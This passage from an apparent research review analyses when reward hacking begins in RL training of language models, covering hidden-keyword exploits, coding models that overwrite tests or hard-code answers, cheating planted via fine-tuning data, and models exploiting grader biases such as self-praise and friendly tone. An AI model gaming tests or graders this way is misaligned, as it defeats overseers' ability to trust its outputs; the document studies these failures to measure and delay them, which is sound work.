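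Another possibility is that the growth rate depends on frequency. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) points out that a constant growth rate requires a particular kind of update, which is not what ordinary policy gradients produce, and calls the model an idealized simplification. In the simplest version of an ordinary gradient update, the log-odds are the only parameter and the expected hidden reward is proportional to $p$. The gradient with respect to the log-odds is then proportional to $p(1-p)$, so a rare exploit gets a much weaker push than a common one. With $c$ as the constant of proportionality, the wait becomes

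$$t_{50} = \frac{1}{c}\left[\frac{1}{p_0}-\frac{1}{1-p_0}-2\,\mathrm{logit}(p_0)\right],$$

which for small $p_0$ is roughly inversely proportional to the baseline. Mei (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, studies this kind of slowness in more general settings and finds that it can be even worse when there are several competing actions, because updates can at first make the best one rarer still.

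The table below shows the waits that each model predicts from the baselines, with the model's constant set to match the wait for "Copper" exactly.

| Word | Growth rate $r$ in its own run | Observed wait | Predicted, constant $r$ | Predicted, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 0.224 | 11 | 19 | 2 |
| Midnight | 0.230 | 18 | 32 | 10 |
| Ocean | 0.122 | 44 | 42 | 30 |
| Copper | 0.128 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
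| Tuesday | 0.064 | > 100 | 50 | 89 |

Neither model fits well. The constant-rate model predicts differences between words that are too small, and the ordinary gradient model is much too fast for the common words. Some of the misfit could be chance, but it is impossible to tell how much from single runs and baselines estimated from a handful of occurrences. For example, "Tuesday" should appear about twice in the first ten steps at its baseline rate, but one run in seven would have no occurrences and another seventh would have four or more.

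Still, baseline frequency alone does not seem to determine the wait. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a similar result for conversational quality, which is not an exploit. The company made the reasoning examples used in fine-tuning more concise, which left the model's score at the start of reinforcement learning unchanged, but the score then rose much faster under the same recipe. The repeated coding runs in the next section also show that a higher initial hacking rate does not always mean an earlier onset.

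The two phases overlap. After one "Tuesday" is rewarded, the word is still rare and the next batches may not contain it, so the search arguably continues. But even if we count every step until an average batch contains one "Tuesday" as search, this is only about 25 of the 100 steps under the logistic model. For "Copper", it is about 7 of 45.

An ordinary plot of the word's frequency cannot easily distinguish steady amplification from a long search, because logistic growth also looks like a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise. At the rate estimated for "Copper", the word would still be at about 4% after 20 steps and 7% after 25, and would then climb to 50% over the last 20 steps. A plot of the log-odds would be more informative, because steady amplification should produce a straight line from the start, while a long search should add a flat stretch before it. Prime Intellect has released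 its environment, so this would be easy to check with several seeds per word.

### Whether rare exploits are only slow

Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe and that rare hacks are "just slow". Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, seem to find the opposite. They rewarded several models for producing one exact film quotation, and estimated each model's starting probability of producing it from 10,000 samples. Qwen2-7B started at 3.5%, stayed on a plateau for 40 steps and ended at 99.9%. Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.48% to only 10%, and Qwen2-1.5B from 0.31% to 0.71%. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, before or after training.

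The 40-step plateau is further evidence that a long delay before reward hacking doesn't always mean the model has yet to find the exploit. A behaviour with a frequency of 3.5% would appear at least once in about 90% of batches of just 64 rollouts, so Qwen2-7B must have come across the quotation almost at once.

The run that ended at 10%, which Clay and colleagues treat as a failure, is censored in survival terms. The odds of the quotation had grown about 23-fold, and with more training the run might have crossed one half or levelled off. The model that never produced the quotation is a more serious counterexample, but it does not contradict Prime Intellect's results either, because the rarest word they tested still had a measurable baseline. Whether an exploit that appears in one in a million rollouts is "just slow" depends mostly on how much training is feasible. At 128 rollouts per step,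 it would take about 7,800 steps on average to sample the exploit once.

The search can be much shorter if the reward gives partial credit. When Clay and colleagues rewarded text for being close to the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50% instead of 10%. On a competition mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 92% with partial credit for intermediate steps, compared with 10% when only the final answer counted. A hidden keyword allows no partial credit, since a rollout either contains it or doesn't. But a flawed grader might well give a slightly higher score to a partial hack. Then $p$ rises before the first complete hack, so using the starting value of $p$ in the discovery formula overestimates the wait.

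### The same word under different tasks

Prime Intellect also kept the secret word, "silver", fixed and varied the visible task. The prompts asked for short texts that met several formal requirements, such as having exactly five sentences and no commas. Five runs used identical prompts and the same hidden incentive but scored the requirements differently.

| Scoring of the visible task | Visible reward during training | Steps to 50% "silver" |
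|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | Rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | Rises from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

In the three fastest runs, nearly all rollouts got the same visible score because the task was either hopeless or trivial, so only the word "silver" distinguished good rollouts from bad ones. In the two slowest runs, the model could still improve at the task, and Prime Intellect argues that such improvement competes with the hidden reward for a limited amount of learning per step.

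Because the prompts were identical, the baseline frequency of "silver" was the same in all five runs, so the differences in waiting time must come from amplification or chance. In the logistic model, growth rates can be compared without knowing the baseline, and the fastest run has twice the rate of the slowest. The competition argument doesn't obviously explain the largest gap between neighbouring rows, 19 steps, because both of those scorings leave room for improvement. With one run per scoring, the difference between the fastest and slowest runs is more reliable than the exact order.

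The researchers added a rule against the exploit itself, requiring that no word contain the letter "v", which rules out "silver", but hacking became stronger. The rule also excluded many ordinary words, so the visible score stopped improving early and the hidden reward became the main thing left to learn.

With no added instruction in the prompt, the 1B model reached onset at step 64. It reached onset at step 41 when told not to write about metals or metallic colours, and at step 51 when given permission to optimise for any scoring pattern. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals makes "silver" more likely, even in an instruction to avoid them. If so, the instruction raised the word's baseline frequency but not necessarily its growth rate. Counting how often "silver" appears under each prompt before training would show whether the baseline differed.

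In the larger Llama 3B model, hacking onset came at step 66 without an instruction and at step 53 with the ban on metals. The 3B run with permission did not hack within 100 steps. This is another censored run, and the same permission went with an earlier onset in the 1B model, so the result is weak evidence that permission protects against hacking.

Prime Intellect also tracked how much the hidden reward varied between rollouts on the same prompt. In every run that hacked, this variance peaked within two steps of onset, when 34% to 58% of responses contained "silver". The peak and onset nearly coincide largely because a reward that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has variance $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.5$, the same threshold that defines onset. The peak therefore marks when amplification is fastest in the logistic model, but it comes too late to serve as a warning.

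### An exploit planted by fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning, and this can change how often an exploit appears at the start. They sometimes use this step to make a desired behaviour more common. Reflection AI's model rarely admitted that it did not know an answer, so the company first fine-tuned it on a set in which 66% of the examples were abstentions, so that later training would have abstentions to reinforce.

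In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied how the same thing can happen by accident. In their task, a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives a solution file and a test file and returns both, so it can cheat by rewriting the test or changing the target. The researchers collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating.

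Without this fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the other six on the o4-mini solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning. All six started with a cheating rate near zero, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B learned to cheat within 100 steps. Their cheating rates peaked at 80–90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its cheating rate stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning, so the few cheating examples were responsible for the hacking in that model.

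Planting an exploit shortens the search for it, perhaps to almost nothing. If a fine-tuned model cheated in 1.2% of its rollouts, a step with 256 rollouts would include at least one cheat about 95% of the time. But planting an exploit does not guarantee that training will amplify it. Llama3.1-8B saw the same examples, yet its cheating rate stayed near zero, and the rates for Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B remained below 20%. These models may have absorbed less of the cheating, or the rewards may have amplified it more slowly.

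Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. Hacking began earliest with 10% and 20% and latest with 5%, as one would expect if a higher starting frequency shortens the wait. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cheating rate eventually reached about 80% with all three percentages, so the percentage affected only the timing.

In the two Qwen models, the dose also affected the final hacking rate. The logistic model does not predict this, because its curve always continues towards 100%. With 5% cheating examples, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. If onset means that half of all rollouts are hacks, both runs count as censored, even though the Coder model was cheating often.

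## Coding runs repeated under many training recipes

The keyword experiments apparently had only one run per word, so chance could account for much of the difference between words. Deng and colleagues repeated their own runs, training Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters a total of 325 times under 33 recipes. The eight recipes they use to test their predictions have ten runs each. This seems to be the largest collection of data on the onset of reward hacking, and it took about 9,000 GPU-hours to produce. The researchers used part of it to build SimHack, a simulator that predicts when hacking will begin under an untried recipe.

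### What the runs contain

| Loophole | Model | Runs | Recipes | Training steps | Average steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten tests | 0.6B | 195 | 20 | 46,572 | 239 |
| Overwritten tests | 4B | 110 | 11 | 21,225 | 193 |
| Visible examples | 0.6B | 10 | 1 | 3,602 | 360 |
| Visible examples | 4B | 10 | 1 | 4,000 | 400 |

Most runs have the loophole from the opening section, where a model can write its own `run_tests()`. In the other 20, the prompts ask for "the most minimalist" code that passes a few visible examples, and any code that passes them earns the full reward, so a model can hard-code the answers. Deng and colleagues count a rollout in these 20 runs as a hack only if it passes every visible example and fails every hidden test. They class a flawed algorithm that passes some hidden tests as "other".

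Onset is again the step at which hacks reach half of all rollouts. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, also trained the 4B model in the overwritten-tests environment, ten times per experiment and for 400 steps, but they count a run as hacking once hacks outnumber correct answers. The model was solving about 35% of problems when hacking began, so a run could meet this criterion with hacks in little more than a third of rollouts. Wang and colleagues require both the gap between the flawed score and a clean score and the frequency of the shortcut among high-scoring answers to pass their thresholds at the same time. Onset steps from the three studies are therefore not directly comparable. Wong and colleagues also summarise their runs by the share that hacked, which isn't enough to draw a survival curve.

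The two coding studies also differ in what a seed changes. In Wong and colleagues' runs, the seed shuffles the order of the problems. Deng and colleagues treat the order as part of the recipe, so two random orders count as two recipes. Their ten runs of one recipe should therefore vary less than ten runs that also differ in order, and a survival curve from them would describe onset under only one problem order.

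### What moved the onset

Deng and colleagues varied the problem order, the number of rollouts per problem and the learning rate while keeping the starting model the same. Each change could shift the onset of reward hacking considerably.

The problem orders included random shuffles, an easy-to-hard order, and two that sorted problems by how often the untrained model hacked on them. The easy-to-hard order, a common choice in practice, led to earlier hacking than many other orders. The researchers suggest this happens because the hard problems come later, when few correct solutions are left to compete with hacks.

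The scoring makes this plausible. The training algorithm takes a rollout's score, subtracts the average for the same problem and divides by the standard deviation. If one of 16 rollouts is a hack and the rest fail, the hack gets an advantage of about 3.9. Correct rollouts earn the same 3.5 points as a hack, so its advantage falls to 1 if seven of the others are correct and to 0 if all of them are. A hack therefore gets the largest advantage on problems the model cannot solve. Wong and colleagues found that including easier problems in training can reduce hacking, which fits the same explanation. Their finding is also consistent with the result for the easy-to-hard order, because adding easy problems changes the mix throughout training, while sorting puts the hard problems together at the end.

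Sorting the problems also makes the hazard depend on how far the run is through the order. With 16 problems per step, one pass through the 992 problems takes 62 steps. If the problems most prone to hacking come last, the model is trained on few of them in about the first 50 steps, and a low hazard over that period would be due more to the schedule than to the model.

More rollouts per problem can make hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues attribute this to discovery, since a larger sample is more likely to include a rare hack. But discovery alone can probably explain only a small shift. If a hack appears in 0.1% of rollouts on every problem, going from 16 to 64 rollouts on each of 16 problems raises the chance of seeing it in a step from 23% to 64%. The average wait for the first hack then falls by less than three steps, from 4.4 to 1.6. If the hack occurs on only a few problems, extra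 rollouts on the other problems don't make it more likely to be found.

Amplification may matter more. A lone success has an advantage of 7.9 in a group of 64 rollouts, compared with 3.9 in a group of 16. With 64 rollouts, it is also four times as likely to occur but has a quarter of the weight in the average, so the expected push towards a rare hack roughly doubles. If onset came in half as many steps, the model would still have produced twice as many rollouts by then. Whether 64 rollouts per group are riskier than 16 therefore depends on whether the training budget is set in steps or in total rollouts.

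Most of the recipes that Deng and colleagues name use a learning rate of $7\times10^{-5}$, and one uses $3\times10^{-5}$. In the previous section's logistic model, the growth rate is proportional to update size, so the lower learning rate would make the wait for onset 2.3 times as long. An onset at step 90 would move to step 210, after the average 4B run ended. The runs with the lower rate do seem to have finished without reaching onset, as the discussion of censoring below explains.

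### Why a higher initial hacking rate can mean a later onset

Deng and colleagues report that in their coding experiments, a model that hacks more often before training can take substantially longer to reach onset than one that hacks less. They cite Prime Intellect's contrasting finding that rarer keywords mostly took longer.

Both can be true, because the wait also depends on the growth rate. In the logistic model, a hack with a frequency of 1% starts at log-odds of −4.6 and one with a frequency of 0.1% starts at −6.9, so at equal growth rates the rarer hack takes 1.5 times as long to reach 50%. If it grows more than 1.5 times as fast, it reaches 50% first. This is plausible, since the estimated growth rates of the keywords differed by a factor of more than three.

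Prime Intellect varied the keyword while holding the model, the task and the learning rate fixed, which removes many of the reasons for growth rates to differ. Two models with different initial hacking rates probably differ in other ways too. One may solve more problems honestly, and then each update would reinforce its hacks less. Whether honest solving has this effect depends on the scoring. In the coding environment, a hack earns no more than a correct solution, whereas a hidden keyword earns extra reward even in a perfect answer. In Prime Intellect's runs, hacking also came early when the visible task was trivially easy.

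The initial rate can also combine behaviours that change very differently during training. In the environment with visible examples, Deng and colleagues looked at rollouts that passed only those examples. Before training, incorrect algorithms were relatively common among these rollouts and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. Counting every such rollout as a hack would give a high initial rate made up mostly of mistakes rather than hacks.

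The initial rate is therefore a reasonable guide when everything else in the recipe is the same. It is a poor guide for choosing between starting models, and it cannot distinguish two recipes that share a starting model. Distinguishing such recipes requires an estimate of growth, which SimHack is designed to learn from earlier runs.

### How SimHack simulates a run

SimHack simulates training without a language model. For each training problem, it tracks the probabilities that a rollout is *correct*, *hacking* or *other*, and updates them as training would.

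The initial probabilities come from sampling the untrained model, 1,024 times per problem in the overwritten-tests environment. SimHack stores them as log-odds relative to "other". For problem $i$,

$$Z_i = \left[\log\frac{p_i^{\text{correct}}}{p_i^{\text{other}}},\ \log\frac{p_i^{\text{hack}}}{p_i^{\text{other}}}\right].$$

If the sample contains no hacks on a problem, the logarithm would be minus infinity, so the simulator uses a small positive probability instead. Training adds an offset $\Delta_{i,t}$, which starts at zero, to these values. If a problem starts with 10% correct rollouts and 0.1% hacks, raising the offset for hacking to 3 brings hacks to about 2% of rollouts, and raising it to 6.8 brings them to about 47%.

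A simulated step then goes as follows:

1. The recipe determines which problems come up and how many rollouts each one gets.
2. SimHack draws the number of correct, hacking and other rollouts on each problem at random from the current probabilities.
3. It scores every rollout relative to the others on the same problem, as the real training algorithm does.
4. It combines these scores into an update for all 992 problems, including those that did not come up.

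Without a smoothing term, the update is

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta_t\,(A_t \odot \Delta_t + b_t),$$

where $\eta_t$ follows the learning rate and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Both $A_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the rollouts just drawn. The term $b_t$ adds to the offsets directly, while $A_t$ strengthens or weakens changes that have already happened. Since all offsets start at zero, only $b_t$ can set off the first change. If $b_t$ were constant and $A_t$ zero, the log-odds of hacking against "other" would grow in a straight line, much as in the logistic model. A positive $A_t$ makes the growth accelerate.

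SimHack spreads each update across problems according to how much a rewarded hack on one problem encourages hacking on each of the others. With two behaviours on 992 problems, a full table of these effects would have nearly four million entries, far too many to estimate from ten runs. The simulator instead gives each combination of problem and behaviour one short list of numbers for its influence on others and another for its susceptibility. It calculates each effect by multiplying the influence list of one combination by the susceptibility list of the other. Because the lists are specific to individual problems, SimHack can make predictions for new recipes on the same pool of problems but not on a new pool.

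*Wrong the Same Way* supports the assumption that hacking spreads between problems.<br>

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) explains that all problems train the same parameters, so training on a problem that accepts a hack makes the hack more likely on every problem, and training on one that rejects it makes it less likely. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model.

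Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6B model under one recipe, choosing the parameters that made the behaviour observed at each step most probable. To predict onset for the 4B model under a new recipe, they ran the simulator 100 times and recorded the step at which hacks first reached half of the rollouts, which gave a distribution of onset steps.

The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for a single 4B run, and the simulations took almost no compute. However, sampling the untrained 4B model 1,024 times on 992 problems takes about a million rollouts, about as many as in 20 average 4B runs at the default 256 per step. Deng and colleagues need to do this only once per starting model, but they do not report how many GPU-hours it takes, so it is unclear how many recipes one must compare before the simulator saves computing time.

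### How noisy a median of five runs is

To test SimHack, the researchers randomly split the ten real runs of each of the eight recipes in half. They used the median onset of one half as the target, and compared how well SimHack and the other half's median predicted it. They repeated this with 100 random splits.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error of the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
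| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss for the 20th percentile | 7.9% | 8.3% |

The 23.5% is the average difference between two medians of five runs of the same recipe. It includes one recipe with an error of zero, almost certainly because its runs never reached onset. The average over the other seven is 26.9%. If onsets were roughly normally distributed, this would mean a standard error of about 24% for a five-run median and a standard deviation of about 44% between single runs. If a recipe's typical onset is step 100, a median of five could easily come out at 76 or 124, and a single run at 56 or 144. Many of the differences between single runs in the keyword experiments are no larger than that.

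SimHack's lead over five real runs comes partly from the design of the test. Splitting ten runs into halves puts at least three of the five earliest onsets in one half and at most two in the other, so the two medians always lie on opposite sides of the middle of the ten. A prediction exactly in the middle would be, on average, about half as far from the target half's median as the other half's median is. For the seven recipes, this would give an error of about 13%, and SimHack's is 12.9%. The simulator therefore did about as well as any fixed prediction could be expected to do, which is impressive for a model fitted to runs of a much smaller network. But the comparison is a poor measure of how close its predictions are to the true medians, since even the middle of ten runs is uncertain by perhaps 16%.

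The rank correlations were computed from only eight recipes, and the recipe without an onset is easy to rank. If both methods always ranked it last, the correlations among the other seven would be about 0.78 and 0.50.

The 20th percentile is the step by which a fifth of runs have begun hacking, so it is more useful than the median to someone who wants to stop training in time. SimHack has almost no advantage over five real runs in predicting it. The loss penalises a prediction that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early by the same amount. SimHack did better than the real runs on four of the seven recipes, but on the recipe with 32 rollouts per problem its loss was 14.4%, against 3.8% for the real runs.

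### Choosing an order that delays hacking

Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to compare orders of the training problems. They designed several orders by hand to delay hacking, picked the four that looked most promising in simulation, and trained real models with them. On average, onset came 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders. The share of correct solutions before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms, so the delay did not impair learning.

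Medians are noisy, so a 30% later onset in a single recipe would be unconvincing, but an average delay of almost 100% across four recipes is hard to attribute to chance. It is less clear how much the simulator contributed to the delay. All the hand-made orders were meant to delay hacking, and the researchers report no real runs for the ones that SimHack rejected, which might have worked nearly as well. The better evidence for the simulator is that its predicted medians had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the real ones across all eight orders.

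### Runs that never reached one half

Deng and colleagues enter clean runs at their last step, $T$. How much this distorts the results depends on the summary used and the number of clean runs. The table below shows two invented recipes, each with ten runs of 200 steps. Recipe A has onsets at steps 60, 80, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and four clean runs. Recipe B has onsets at steps 100, 140 and 180, and seven clean runs.

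| Summary | Recipe A | Recipe B | Apparent delay | What the data support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 88 | 172 | 95% | 95% |
| Median | 140 | 200 | 43% | At least 43% |
| Mean | 142 | 182 | 28% | 28% more unhacked time within 200 steps |

If all runs have the same length, the median of ten is correct as long as at least six have reached onset, and three onsets are enough for the 20th percentile. Recipe B's median is "more than 200", so the apparent delay of 43% is a lower bound. If recipe A's median were also at the limit, the delay would appear to be zero and the data would not show which recipe leads to hacking first. The means are valid only as restricted means up to step 200.

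The same convention could affect the 96.6% figure. The true delay would be larger if some of the selected orders had medians at the last step, and it could be smaller if some of the ordinary orders did. Deng and colleagues do not say how many runs of each order ended clean.

Prediction errors can become meaningless because the simulated runs, like the real ones, stop at $T$. If more than half of the runs in each group stay clean, both medians equal $T$ and the error is zero. A recipe with a true median of 250 and a simulated median of 2,000 would then count as a perfect prediction.

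This has very probably happened with `baseline_lr3e5`, the recipe with the lower learning rate. Its error is 0.0000 for both SimHack and the five real runs, at both the median and the 20th percentile. The paper doesn't explain these zeros, but the two halves of the real runs must have agreed in essentially all 100 random divisions. That requires at least seven of the ten runs to have the same onset step, which is very unlikely for independent runs unless the shared value was the last step. If it was, no run could have had a higher value and at most one could have had a lower one, so nine or ten of the runs must have ended without reaching onset.

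Ten runs without hacking would be encouraging, but they would not establish that the lower learning rate is safe, because the exact 95% interval for the share of runs that hack by step $T$ would extend up to 31%. They would show that SimHack correctly predicts that most runs finish the training budget without hacking, but not that it can predict *when* hacking begins under such a recipe.

Different run lengths would cause further trouble, as the crashed run did in the worked example. The averages in the first table of this section range from 193 to 400 steps, so the 325 runs did not all share one limit. Runs within one recipe may well have had equal lengths, with at least one apparent exception. Deng and colleagues describe runs of up to 400 steps in the environment with visible examples, but the ten 0.6B runs there total 398 steps fewer than ten full runs would. One run may have failed almost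 immediately, or several may have ended somewhat early. The lost steps do not affect onset for runs that had already begun hacking, but any shortened run that had not is censored before step 400.

### One survival curve per recipe

A separate Kaplan-Meier curve for each recipe would avoid most of these problems. The curve for `baseline_lr3e5` would presumably stay at or near 1 to its end, instead of falling to zero at step $T$. Pooling all 33 recipes into one curve would make as little sense as pooling the keywords.

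The survival curves need only a table with one row per run: the recipe, the seed, the onset step if there was one, the last step observed, the planned length, and the reason for any early stop. The planned length matters for censoring, and it may also determine how quickly the learning rate falls along its cosine schedule. If it does, a 200-step run differs from the first half of a 400-step run, and the two should have separate survival curves.

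With the share of hacks at every step, one could also recalculate onset for other thresholds, such as 10% or 30%, and check whether the recipes stay in the same order. Records of individual rollouts would be even more useful. They contain rewards as well as behaviour, so they would show when each run first produced a rewarded hack, and therefore how much of the time before onset was spent discovering the hack and how much amplifying it. For the keywords, this split could only be estimated from a model.

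Even then, curves from ten runs would have wide intervals, and many pairs of recipes would be impossible to tell apart. If the standard deviation between runs is about 44% of a typical onset, the difference between the mean onsets of two ten-run recipes has a standard error of about 20% of that onset. Only differences of around 40% or more would be clearly detectable.

Outside researchers cannot yet draw these curves because the paper reports prediction errors for each recipe but not the onset steps of individual runs. Deng and colleagues promise the dataset for "a future revision".

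## Judge biases exploited early, late or not at all

In the coding environments, a program could check whether an answer was a hack. No such program exists for open-ended tasks such as medical advice, so developers often use a second language model to grade the answers, and the model being trained can exploit any bias in the grader. This makes it harder to say at which step hacking begins. Wang and colleagues planted such biases in their environment, CHERRL, and their results show how much the onset step can depend on how onset is defined.

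### Eight runs with one planted bias each

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on two data sets: HealthBench, which contains medical questions, and VerInstruct, which contains instructions with checkable constraints. Two judges, both based on the larger model Qwen3.5-27B, graded every answer. One scored its quality against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The other looked only for the planted bias. The reward was

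$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + 0.5\cdot\text{bonus},$$

where the bonus is 1 if the answer shows the biased pattern and 0 if it doesn't. Because the researchers recorded both parts, they could see how much of a rising reward came from the bias.

The lexical bias favoured certain words, such as "empower" on VerInstruct. The tone bias favoured friendly closing phrases, the self-praise bias favoured claims that the answer was good, and the format bias favoured a fixed structure.

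| Bias | Data set | Reference onset | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | HealthBench | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Lexical | HealthBench | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Lexical | VerInstruct | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| Tone | VerInstruct | none | – | – |
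| Format | HealthBench | none | – | – |

Each row is a single run. The range shows how far the onset moves under different thresholds, and the odds ratio measures how strongly the biased pattern is associated with good answers early in training. The two self-praise runs began hacking within 18 steps of each other and the two lexical runs within 25, which suggests that the kind of bias matters more than the data set. But the tone and format biases each led to hacking on only one of the two data sets.

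### Twelve thresholds for one onset

Wang and colleagues track two signals. The *reward gap* is the average difference between the biased and the unbiased score. The *shortcut prevalence* is the percentage of high-scoring answers (those with a biased score of at least 0.99) that match a text pattern for the bias. They average both signals over five neighbouring steps to reduce noise. Onset is the first step at which both signals have reached their thresholds.

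Since no threshold is obviously right, the researchers try three for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the prevalence (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). Each of the twelve pairs gives a candidate onset. The most frequent candidate becomes the reference onset, with ties going to the earlier step. The earliest and latest candidates give the range.

In five of the six runs, the reference is also the earliest candidate, probably because the prevalence tends to pass its threshold before the gap does. An answer with the bonus needs an unbiased score of only 0.49 to count as high-scoring, compared with 0.99 for an answer without it, so biased answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones. If the gap is always the slower signal, the twelve pairs produce only three different steps, each four times, and the tie-break picks the earliest. The reference onset is then the step at which the gap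 reaches 0.08. Each biased answer adds 0.5 to the gap, so this happens when about 16% of all answers earn the bonus.

The self-praise run on VerInstruct has a reference of 478 and a range of 478 to 492, so the choice of threshold hardly matters. The format run on the same data set has a reference of 301 and a range of 301 to 443. Wang and colleagues attribute this wider range to a gradual change in the run's answers, from a loose three-part structure to a rigid template. People also find such transitions hard to place. Five of the researchers labelled 120 answers from four runs as showing no shortcut, a weak one or a dominant one, without knowing the training step. They disagreed on 35 answers, and all but one of these disagreements were between neighbouring labels.

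### A missing step and a disputed step

A range like 301 to 443 looks like interval censoring, where a model's onset falls between two widely spaced tests. More frequent tests would narrow the range.

The range for the format run comes instead from using different pairs of thresholds, each of which defines hacking differently. Wang and colleagues recorded the signals throughout training, so each pair gives an exact onset, and more measurements would not narrow the range.

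The ten invented runs from the worked example, six of which hacked, show the difference. If the researcher had tested them only every 50 steps, she would know only that three onsets lay between steps 50 and 100, two between 100 and 150, and one between 200 and 250. The crashed run would count as clean up to its last test at step 100.

Suppose instead that the researcher tests at every step but lowers the criterion from half of the rollouts to a fifth. Say each hacked run meets this criterion 15 steps earlier, and one of the three clean runs meets it at step 300 without ever reaching half.

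| Step | Original estimate | Tests every 50 steps | Lower criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.90 | Between 0.70 and 1 | 0.70 |
| 125 | 0.60 | Between 0.47 and 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 400 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

When tests are infrequent, the survival curve has gaps. The estimate at step 100 is $7/10$. Six runs remain under observation, and two are hacking at the next test, so the estimate at step 150 is $0.70 \times 4/6 = 0.47$. The data do not determine where the curve falls between the two tests, and Collett notes in *Interval censored survival data* that the survival function is undefined within such intervals. The restricted mean to step 400 could be anywhere from 202 to 234 steps, depending on where in each interval the onsets fall. The width of this range is the distance between tests times the total drop of the curve, so testing every ten steps would narrow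 it to about six steps.

The lower criterion gives a complete curve, but its restricted mean is 201 steps, compared with 223 under the original criterion. Each value is correct for its own definition of hacking, so the researcher should report two curves instead of one with a wide band.

When tests are rare, a common shortcut is to record each onset at the test that revealed it. In this example, the restricted mean would then be 234 instead of 223. The slides *Interval censoring* explain that this bias depends on the detection delay and on how far the survival curve falls during it. The bias can be avoided by using the probability of an onset between the last clean test at step $L$ and the first positive test at step $R$, which is $S(L)-S(R)$. The *Turnbull estimator* finds the survival curve that makes all such observations together most probable. If every run follows the same test schedule,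 it reduces to the simple calculation above.

Entering the format run this way, with $L = 301$ and $R = 443$, would be wrong. The method would treat the run as poorly observed and give it little influence on where the curve falls between those steps, although the researchers know its history as well as any other run's.

### Lower thresholds are closer to discovery

Deng and colleagues date onset to when half of all rollouts are hacks. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses a quarter, and counts a rollout as a hack if its flawed reward is at least 0.8 and its true reward is below 0.1. A lower threshold, such as 2% of rollouts, would place onset closer to when the model discovers the hack.

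In the logistic model from the keyword experiments, a hack that starts at a frequency of 0.1% and grows at the rate estimated for "Copper" reaches 2% at step 24, 16% at step 41, 25% at step 45 and 50% at step 54. A 2% criterion would cut the wait by more than half compared with a 50% criterion, and most of the steps it removes belong to amplification.

A very low threshold can cause false alarms. If a model hacks in a steady 1% of rollouts, a step with 256 rollouts has about a 4.5% chance of containing six or more hacks, which is enough to exceed a 2% threshold. Over 50 steps, the chance of this happening at least once is about 90%. Averaging over five steps, as Wang and colleagues do, reduces the chance of a false alarm at any one step to less than 1 in 1,000.

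The threshold also determines which runs count as censored. The models of Khalifa and colleagues that levelled off below one half would count as hacked under a 2% criterion. When Wang and colleagues repeated the format run with a bonus of 0.3 instead of 0.5, they reported onset at step 316 under the loosest thresholds but only "360+" under the strictest, so the same run is an observed event under some thresholds and right-censored under others.

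The choice of onset criterion can also change comparisons between runs. In the lexical run on HealthBench, shortcut prevalence reached 20% at step 93 and 60% at step 111. In the format run on VerInstruct, it reached 20% at step 171 but only 30% at step 311. With a criterion of 20% prevalence, onset comes 78 steps earlier in the lexical run than in the format run. By the reference onsets, the gap is 210 steps. With a 50% criterion, the format run might never have counted as hacking.

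### Discoverability and exploitability

Wang and colleagues describe each bias by two properties. *Discoverability* is how soon the model finds the bias, which they measure by the onset step. *Exploitability* is how fast hacking grows after onset.

Exploitability was measured by asking Qwen3-4B directly to produce each pattern, 300 times per bias. It succeeded in 100% of attempts for lexical bias, 98.7% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format. The format run was also the only one in which the shortcut did not become much more common within 100 steps of onset. A pattern the model often gets wrong would plausibly spread slowly, but the evidence is one slow run. The ability to produce a pattern also does not predict onset well, since self-praise was easy to produce but had the latest onset.

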